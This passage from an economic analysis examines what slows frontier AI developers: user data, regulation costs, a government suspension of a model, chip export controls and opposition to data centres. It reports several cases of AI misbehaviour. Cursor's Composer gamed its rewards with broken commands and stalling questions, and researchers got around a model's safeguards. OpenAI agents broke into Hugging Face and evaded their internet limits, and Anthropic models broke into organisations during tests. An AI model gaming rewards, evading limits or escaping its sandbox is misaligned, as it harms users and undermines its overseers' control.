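So OpenAI could do without these ratings, and at least in this case its model was better without them. The ratings may still be useful if they are given less weight, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But they mainly measure whether people enjoyed an answer, and are a poor guide to whether a model can do a month of an engineer's work.

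### What do coding tools gain from their users?

The best recent measurements come from Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool and its own AI model, Composer. When Composer changes a program, the user can keep the change, undo it or complain. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards, trains Composer on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so the model can learn things from real users that it can't learn from artificial tasks.

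daily.dev summarises Cursor's results from 2026. After training on billions of tokens from users, Composer 1.5's changes stayed in people's programs 2.28 per cent more often. Complaints and other dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting times by 10.3 per cent. These are useful gains for a product but small ones compared with the progress between generations of models. Cursor took the measurements itself.

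Composer also learned to cheat, sometimes by issuing broken commands to avoid a bad score, or by asking unnecessary questions to delay a change that the user might reject. Cursor had to correct the rewards, so more user data alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 did better on coding tests than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and credits the improvement to more training, harder artificial tasks and new methods. Nobody outside Cursor can tell how much its users' data contributed.

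A boycott can't stop frontier developers from getting coding sessions from their own engineers, who use AI agents all day. These engineers also work on the problems that matter most for speeding up AI research.

### Is opting out as effective as leaving?

A person who opts out of training but keeps a paid subscription still helps pay for the developer's chips. Opting out keeps only their future data out of training, and the developer doesn't have to retrain models already trained on their old chats. The developer may also still count how often they use the product. If they leave, the developer loses both their money and their future data, though a rival that trains on chats may get both if they switch to it.

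A campaign might persuade many more people to opt out than to take other actions, because opting out takes almost no effort. However, Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of search engine users never reconsider their default, even if they would prefer another search engine. Many chatbot users probably give just as little thought to their privacy settings. If a law banned training on chats without active permission, developers could not train on the chats of users who never change those settings.

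Most data from business use is already unavailable for training. Anthropic's change doesn't apply to Claude for Work, its government and education products, or programs that companies connect directly to Claude. When a company cancels one of these contracts, Anthropic loses a lot of revenue but probably no training data.

### How many people would have to opt out?

Suppose one in every hundred ChatGPT users rates one answer a week, and OpenAI wants a million ratings to train its next model. Both numbers are invented, but they show how large a campaign would have to be.

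| Users who opt out | Ratings left each week | Time to collect a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 million | 14 hours |
| 50% | 6 million | 28 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 million | 6 days |
| 99% | 120,000 | 8 weeks |

Even if 1.08 billion people opted out, OpenAI would wait less than a week for the ratings. It could also collect them while it did other work, which wouldn't delay the model at all.

Cursor's method is more sensitive to losing user data because it needs reactions to the newest version of the model and can't simply reuse old records. If the time needed to collect data determines how often Cursor can release a version, and half of its users stopped sharing, each version would take about ten hours instead of five. This could slow small improvements to the product, but Cursor could train less often or rely more on artificial tasks.

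A small group could have more effect if it supplies most of the data on a rare subject. If only 2,000 specialists use a chatbot for a particular kind of engineering, and 1,800 of them opt out, the developer loses nine-tenths of what it could learn from them. It would have to hire specialists or do without the data. But many such specialists use AI through their employers, whose contracts may already bar the developer from training on their work.

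## Do the costs of complying with regulation slow the largest developers?

The largest AI developers can probably comply with today's AI laws for a few million dollars a year, which would delay them by hours at most. Rules that make a developer wait could slow it much more, because it may have to pay for computing it isn't using. Anthropic, for example, owes its suppliers an average of $194 million a day for computing, most of it whether or not it uses the chips. But neither the EU's AI Act nor the new US state laws make frontier developers get official approval before they train or release a model.

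### What do the laws require?

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report accidents.

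According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers had to follow these rules for new models from August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. For older models, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The drafters of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these requirements, expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time. The think tank interface calculated that the Act's initial threshold would cover about 33 models.

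California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed similar laws for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the work falls on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and a report on each new model before releasing it.

Illinois goes further by requiring these developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following the law. The auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

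The table's comparison of state laws comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the EU fine comes from ASIS International. The EU deadlines come from the code of practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists the 2-, 5- and 10-day deadlines, and the code allows 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health or property.

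| Law | Time to report a serious accident | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | From 2028 | $3 million |

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of about $68 billion a year, an EU fine of 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The largest state fine would equal about 23 minutes of revenue. A large developer therefore has a much stronger financial reason to obey the EU's rules, though breaking a state law could also damage its reputation.

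### What does compliance cost?

Nobody has published a frontier developer's actual compliance costs. The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which assumes that a developer needs five extra people, paid San Francisco salaries, for three months to test each model. It adds the cost of outside tests, documentation and a system for checking quality. For a model trained with 10^26 calculations, the total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of a €2 billion investment.

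The percentage is low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. The estimate also covers the European Parliament's draft, not the final Act. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate a low cost. But it chose the strictest draft under discussion, and even if the true cost were ten times higher, a frontier developer could easily pay it.

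Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, arrived at similarly small numbers in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart asked several AI models how many hours a developer would need to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act that included audits. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. Rinehart calls the first-year burden effectively one full-time employee.

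AI models may not be good at estimating such costs. In an earlier comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, models estimated how many hours it would take to comply with a proposed federal reporting rule in the first year. The official figure was 333 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

An audit could cost more than all of this paperwork. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives loose estimates from around $300,000 to several million dollars a year. The table uses a cost of $5 million for a thorough audit and $200 per hour of work. It compares a developer that has just reached the $500 million threshold with Anthropic.

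| Estimate | Cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $68 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft rules, for one very large model | €1.4 million | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, first year, highest estimate | $560,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Thorough yearly audit | $5 million | 1% | 0.007% |

Suppose all the rules together cost Anthropic $50 million a year, ten times the price of that audit. If Anthropic took this money from the $70.7 billion it owes for computing over a year, it would fall behind by four and a half hours.

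Much larger percentages appear in debates about the AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. The estimate comes from a study of the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and assumes a system that costs about €170,000 to build, so compliance would cost less than €30,000. Applying the same percentage to a frontier model would give a compliance cost of hundreds of millions of euros.

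### Why do small companies pay more?

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for every company. In the estimates by The Future Society, a model that uses 100 times as much computing costs only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance. The cost therefore falls from 1.34 per cent of the investment to 0.07 per cent. Other costs grow with the company:

*compliance burden = fixed cost ÷ revenue + proportional rate*

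A $5 million audit would cost a company that earns $10 million a year half its revenue. A law that made every developer use 5 per cent of its research compute for safety tests would instead impose a proportional burden, as would a tax on computing. By the formula for lost compute, the testing requirement would put a frontier developer about two weeks behind, a far longer delay than an audit would cause.

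Fixed costs can protect a large company if they keep smaller rivals out of the market. Investors may also avoid a start-up that has to hire lawyers before it has any customers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. This could mean that OpenAI expects the law to hurt its competitors more. But OpenAI may also prefer similar rules across states, and it already did some of what the law requires.

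The state laws offer large developers little protection from start-ups, because the most expensive duties don't apply below $500 million of revenue. A company that has just passed that threshold might spend 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The EU has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models, so its rules could be a heavier burden for a small developer that trains a large model.

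### What happened after Europe's privacy law?

The best evidence on how regulation affects digital companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. It restricts how companies of almost any size use personal data.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment in young European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The number of investment deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. These figures cover only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law. The effect would also look larger if anything else made American start-ups more attractive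 at the same time.

Small app developers seem to have suffered too. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half afterwards. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, and Google was removing low-quality apps around the same time. The fall in new apps may matter more, because developers can't know in advance which will succeed.

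Companies that stayed in business used less data. Using records from a large cloud company, Mert Demirer and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than similar American firms. This was about what they would expect if the law had made data 20 per cent more expensive.

Large technology companies may even have benefited. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside services, such as advertising and visitor tracking, in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so the market for these services became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect on advertising services lasted longer.

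GDPR is a poor guide to how much compliance costs slow frontier AI development, because it changes how companies handle data in their everyday business, while the AI laws mostly require a few very rich companies to write reports and run tests. An AI law that raised the cost of every training run, as GDPR raised the cost of data, could slow large developers too.

### French companies with 49 employees

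In France, many labour rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. For example, it must then set up a works council and share some of its profits with staff. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) to study whether rules discourage companies from innovating.

They found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate than slightly smaller ones. When demand for their products grew, these companies also increased their patenting less than others did. A new product might make a company grow past the threshold, so a company with 49 employees has less to gain from inventing one.

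Aghion and his colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules have the same effect as a 2.5 per cent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4 per cent. Most of this loss is in small improvements to existing products. Companies seem to pursue radical inventions about as often as before, perhaps because the profit from a major success is worth the extra regulation.

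A company with revenue of $490 million might likewise hesitate to grow past the threshold in the American AI laws. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn at least 100 times that much, so they can't avoid the rules by growing a little more slowly. The model also treats the French rules as a proportional cost to every company above their threshold, whereas the costs of the AI laws are mostly fixed and so should discourage a very large company much less.

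### Can rules make companies invent more?

In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict environmental rules can push companies to find better methods, and that the savings can sometimes cover the cost of complying. Later studies support the first claim better than the second.

Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but found no clear increase in patents. In 2016, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated that the EU's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories pay for their emissions, increased regulated companies' patents for low-carbon technology by up to 10 per cent without reducing their other patents.

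Rules also affect what companies try to invent. American rules once required new coal power stations to install equipment to remove sulphur, whatever their emissions. David Popp found that inventors at that time mostly made the equipment cheaper to run. After a 1990 law let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur, inventors also made equipment that removed more sulphur.

AI developers might respond to safety rules by finding faster ways to test models or better ways to block dangerous requests. This work could take researchers and chips away from making models more capable, but it could also help developers release those models sooner.

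### When a developer has to wait

How much a regulatory review slows development depends on whether the developer can keep working during it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and a regulator takes 30 days to review each one. If the developer can work on the next model during the review, the public gets each model a month late, but the developer still finishes four a year. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next one, each model takes about four months and it finishes three a year.

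Developers can also use a model for their own research before they release it, so a delay that applies only to customers mainly reduces sales.

Late launches in Europe have not held back the frontier either. Google opened its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Anthropic opened its Claude website to the EU in May 2024, about ten months after the United States. Meta's assistant reached Europe in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch. The models already existed and Americans were using them, so the delays only left Europeans with older technology.

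### Why did the US government stop Claude Fable 5?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a more powerful model with tighter restrictions. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent it.

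The order even covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest owners, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the method made the model identify certain software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

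The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so part of the reason remains unclear. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) mentions a report that officials suspected Chinese developers of copying the model's abilities by training on its answers.

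Anthropic built a filter rather than retraining Fable 5. The filter detects the reported kind of request and sends it to an older model, which Anthropic says blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of tests. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reports. Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the suspension.

The suspension seems to have cost Anthropic little. Its other models stayed available, including those behind its fast-growing programming tool. FutureSearch left its forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but it became more worried about bad outcomes and lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. Anthropic went public in November 2026.

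Anthropic's growth slowed in the following quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Even if the suspension had stopped all of Anthropic's research, it would have delayed the company by at most about 18 days. The actual delay was probably much shorter. Foreign employees lost access to the best models, but Anthropic's engineers could still use its older models and train new ones.

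A longer order could do much more damage. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If investors came to expect a months-long suspension, they might pay less for Anthropic's shares even in years without one.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own training

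The largest developers have lost more research time to their own security incidents than to any AI law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August.

In September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. By the end of November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2.

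Anthropic's pause was narrower. In August, the company said it had stopped its external cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

As in Gan's pause scenario, even a complete two-week stop would delay a developer by less than two weeks if new chips kept arriving. OpenAI's first pause covered only part of its research, so the delay was probably a few days. The wider pause in September could have caused a longer delay, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much research it stopped. A law that forced developers to pause after every serious incident would slow them much more than present laws, which mostly require them to report the incident.

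### Did regulation stop nuclear power?

American electricity companies ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973 but only 4 in 1975. They later cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. During the same decade, regulators added many safety requirements, and the time needed to build a reactor rose from about six years to more than ten.

In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly changing regulatory requirements had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear power station, after adjusting for inflation. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to meet a new rule, and they paid interest on their loans during the delays.

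If a company spends the same amount each year and pays 10 per cent interest, the interest adds about 35 per cent to the cost of a reactor that takes six years to build, and about 87 per cent if the same work takes twelve years.

But demand for nuclear power was also falling. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards, so companies needed fewer new power stations of any kind. High interest rates also made reactors less attractive. Orders collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to another round of strict requirements.

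A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase in nuclear reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as engineering and supervising workers, not from the reactor's equipment. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may have caused some of the extra engineering and supervision, so its effect is hard to separate completely from other causes.

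South Korea built many similar reactors without the same rise in costs, according to a comparison by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. Safety rules therefore don't have to make each reactor more expensive than the last. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that the comparison leaves out interest, which long delays would increase.

Regulation probably worsened the decline in American reactor building, even if it didn't start it. It could do this because companies needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. If AI developers needed similar licences, they might have to pay for chips they couldn't use yet. A developer that left $10 billion of chips idle for six months would waste about $1 billion if the chips stayed useful for five years, and more if they became outdated sooner.

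### What if developers had to pay for the harm they cause?

If a law makes a developer pay for accidents, its costs depend on how dangerous its models are:

*expected yearly cost = chance of an accident in a year × damage × share the developer has to pay*

Compulsory insurance turns this into an annual bill for the developer. The table assumes an accident that would cause $100 billion of damage, and an insurer that covers all of it and charges exactly the expected cost, though a real insurer would charge more. The last column assumes that Anthropic pays the premium entirely by buying less computing.

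| Chance of the accident in a year | Yearly premium | Share of $68 billion revenue | Delay for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 0.01% | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 0.15% | 9 hours |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 1.5% | 4 days |

Even the highest premium would slow Anthropic only a little. The premium might mainly make safety work profitable. If a $200 million research project cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it would save $500 million a year in premiums. Lowering the risk would save little on audits, because an audit costs roughly the same however much risk the auditors find.

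The threat of lawsuits can still reduce innovation, sometimes by deterring a company's suppliers. Around 1990, American patients sued over faulty jaw implants, and some also sued the chemical companies that made the materials. Several suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for implants fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices. If courts held chip makers or cloud companies responsible for what AI models do, those suppliers might demand protection from lawsuits before they served a developer.

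In other cases, the possibility of being sued encourages invention. Galasso and Luo also found that companies patented fewer medical devices when American states limited how much patients could win by suing doctors, probably because doctors became less willing to pay for devices that made treatment safer.

Developers are least able to pay for the largest accidents. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company worth $1.1 trillion couldn't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent an accident that large. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

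American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each buys about $500 million of cover, and all operators together would pay for damage above that, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law limits what they owe beyond this sum, so their premiums don't reflect the worst accidents.

AI developers might have trouble buying even this much insurance. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If a law required $100 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, a developer would have to stop, however much money it had.

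## What happens when chips, electricity or building permits are restricted or taxed?

A 10 per cent tax on compute would probably delay a rich developer by less than a month, because it could pay the tax and keep most of its chips. A limit on the number of chips can slow development much more. American export controls have left Chinese developers short of compute for research, although they have found several ways around the rules. In the United States, local opposition stopped data centres worth $260 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by the highest count, but companies might not have built many of them anyway.

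### A higher price or fewer chips

Suppose an invented developer can rent any number of chips for $20,000 a year each, and has these uses for them:

| Use | Chips | What each chip is worth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | $60,000 |
| Training the next model | 30,000 | $50,000 |
| Promising experiments | 25,000 | $35,000 |
| Long-shot experiments | 5,000 | $21,000 |

Every use of a chip is worth more than the $20,000 rent, so the developer rents 100,000 chips. If a tax raises the price to $22,000, the developer gives up the long shots and keeps 95,000 chips. Even a 50 per cent tax wouldn't make it give up any more. But if a law allows it only 70,000 chips, it also loses all its experiments. A tax would have to raise the price by more than 75 per cent to have the same effect.

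With the limit in place, the developer would pay up to $35,000 to rent one more chip, which normally costs $20,000. Anyone who gets around the limit can earn the difference, so strict limits tend to attract smugglers.

Developers currently seem willing to pay a lot for chips, as Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases suggest. Over several years, they may be more sensitive to price because they can redesign their models or drop products that are no longer profitable.

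As demand grows, a tax at a fixed rate lowers compute purchases but lets them keep growing, while a fixed limit stops their growth. If a developer would otherwise buy four times as much compute next year, and its price elasticity of demand is 1, a tax would have to quadruple the price to keep its purchases flat. With an elasticity of 0.3, the price would have to rise about a hundredfold, although no developer's elasticity would stay the same over such a range.

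The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a tax and a limit depends on whether it would be worse to misjudge the cost or the quantity. A government that taxes chips knows what each extra chip will cost but has to guess how many chips companies will buy. If it limits the number of chips instead, it knows the quantity but has to guess the cost, which is better if slightly too much compute would be very dangerous.

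### American limits on chips for China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These were about as fast at AI calculations but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them just within the rules. The government restricted them too a year later. Nvidia's next Chinese chip, the H20, was much slower at training but good at answering users' requests. The government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

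In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed exports of the H200 to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the chip as fully capable of training modern large models. Under the detailed rules, set out in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), each chip had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff, and China could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use.

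In practice, the Chinese government decided how many of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But the Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips and held back permission for large imports. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

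Chinese developers could also legally rent chips abroad, and UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports that leading ones had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips this way. On 16 November the United States moved to restrict this too, by requiring large foreign data centres that want Nvidia's advanced chips to certify that they don't serve Chinese customers.

The bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in sales next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times Nvidia's annual direct sales to China at the last quarter's rate. If Jefferies is roughly right, the loophole had become much larger than the permitted trade. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue overall because it has a long queue of other customers. If so, the rule would move chips from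 Chinese developers to their rivals without reducing the world's supply.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000.

### How short of compute are Chinese developers?

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The falling share makes the export controls look more effective than they were, because Nvidia's sales to China rose from $5.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2024 while its sales elsewhere grew much faster. Many of the chips China bought were weaker ones.

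Epoch AI researchers listed the world's known AI supercomputers in early 2025 and found that about 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies may hide more of theirs. If a Chinese developer had a fifth of an American rival's compute, and both grew fourfold a year, the Chinese developer would be about 14 months behind according to the delay formula, not counting anything it learned from the leader.

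Chinese chips fill part of the gap. An American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 units of its main AI chip in 2026. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would therefore match about a year of that planned production.

Chinese developers have complained openly about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it couldn't get enough chips. A limit on quantity has this effect, whereas a high price alone would have made Tencent spend more or choose to buy less.

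Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of it to research for its next models. The shortage of compute had reduced his team's research first. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

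These executives might exaggerate to persuade Washington to let them buy more chips. But Beijing wants companies to praise Chinese chips, so complaining also carries some risk.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and said the final training run had cost $5.6 million, far less than people expected for a model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek calculated this by pricing 2.8 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour, and did not include earlier experiments or staff. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become more efficient.

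One of DeepSeek's methods fits this explanation very well. The H800 exchanged data slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. A company with unrestricted H100s would have had much less reason to do this.

Other savings would have been worth making anyway. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run. Google researchers had published this kind of design in 2017, when Google had no shortage of chips. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was about as cheap as one would expect from the industry's normal progress, because it matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

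DeepSeek was also less short of chips than is often said. Its parent, an investment fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the export controls began, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The shortage was probably worse for later models. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that V3.2 still had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

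Economists have studied similar cases since John Hicks suggested in 1932 that companies invent ways to use less of whatever becomes expensive. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), Walker Hanlon looked at the American Civil War, which cut Britain off from its main supplier of cotton. British inventors quickly patented more machines for preparing Indian cotton, which was harder to clean. This didn't prevent a severe shortage, and British mills used less than half as much cotton in 1862 as in 1860.

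David Popp found in 2002 that when energy prices rose by 10 per cent, the share of American patents that were for energy technology eventually rose by about 3.5 per cent. If AI researchers responded as weakly, doubling the price of compute would raise the share of their effort spent on saving it by about a quarter, which seems unlikely to double how efficiently they use it.

Daron Acemoglu showed in 2010 that scarcity can also discourage invention, when new technology makes the scarce thing more valuable instead of replacing it. This may well apply to AI, because researchers need compute to test methods for saving compute. A developer that doubles its efficiency but has only a fifth of its rival's chips can do only two-fifths as much. If it publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, the rival can use them on all of its own chips.

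### How many data centres has local opposition stopped?

American developers can buy the best chips, but they also need data centres to house them. Many people who live near proposed data centres object to the noise and to their use of water and electricity. The main counts of stopped projects differ by a factor of two, even for the same three months.

| Counted by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
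|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained opposition | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped after community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

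The 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026), and those for the next two quarters come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Delayed projects can still open. Data Center Watch's first report found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, according to Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash*, a blog post by a company that works on data centres.

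Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that about half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost, so the total value of cancelled projects may be higher than reported. But a company can also cancel a project because it has lost its customer or can't borrow, so these figures may overstate the effect of local opposition.

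Relae has the lowest count, but it is still more than double its count for the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

Opponents don't always win. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began a few weeks later.

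### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals for new data centres to connect to the main Texas power grid until officials had audited the projects. Companies had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of new power, more than five times the most Texans have ever used at once. About 90 per cent of it was for data centres.

The chair of Texas's utility commission said in June that much of the electricity demand companies have requested would never arrive, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Companies can ask for power at several sites and build at only one. A state law now makes them disclose duplicate requests and show that they control the land.

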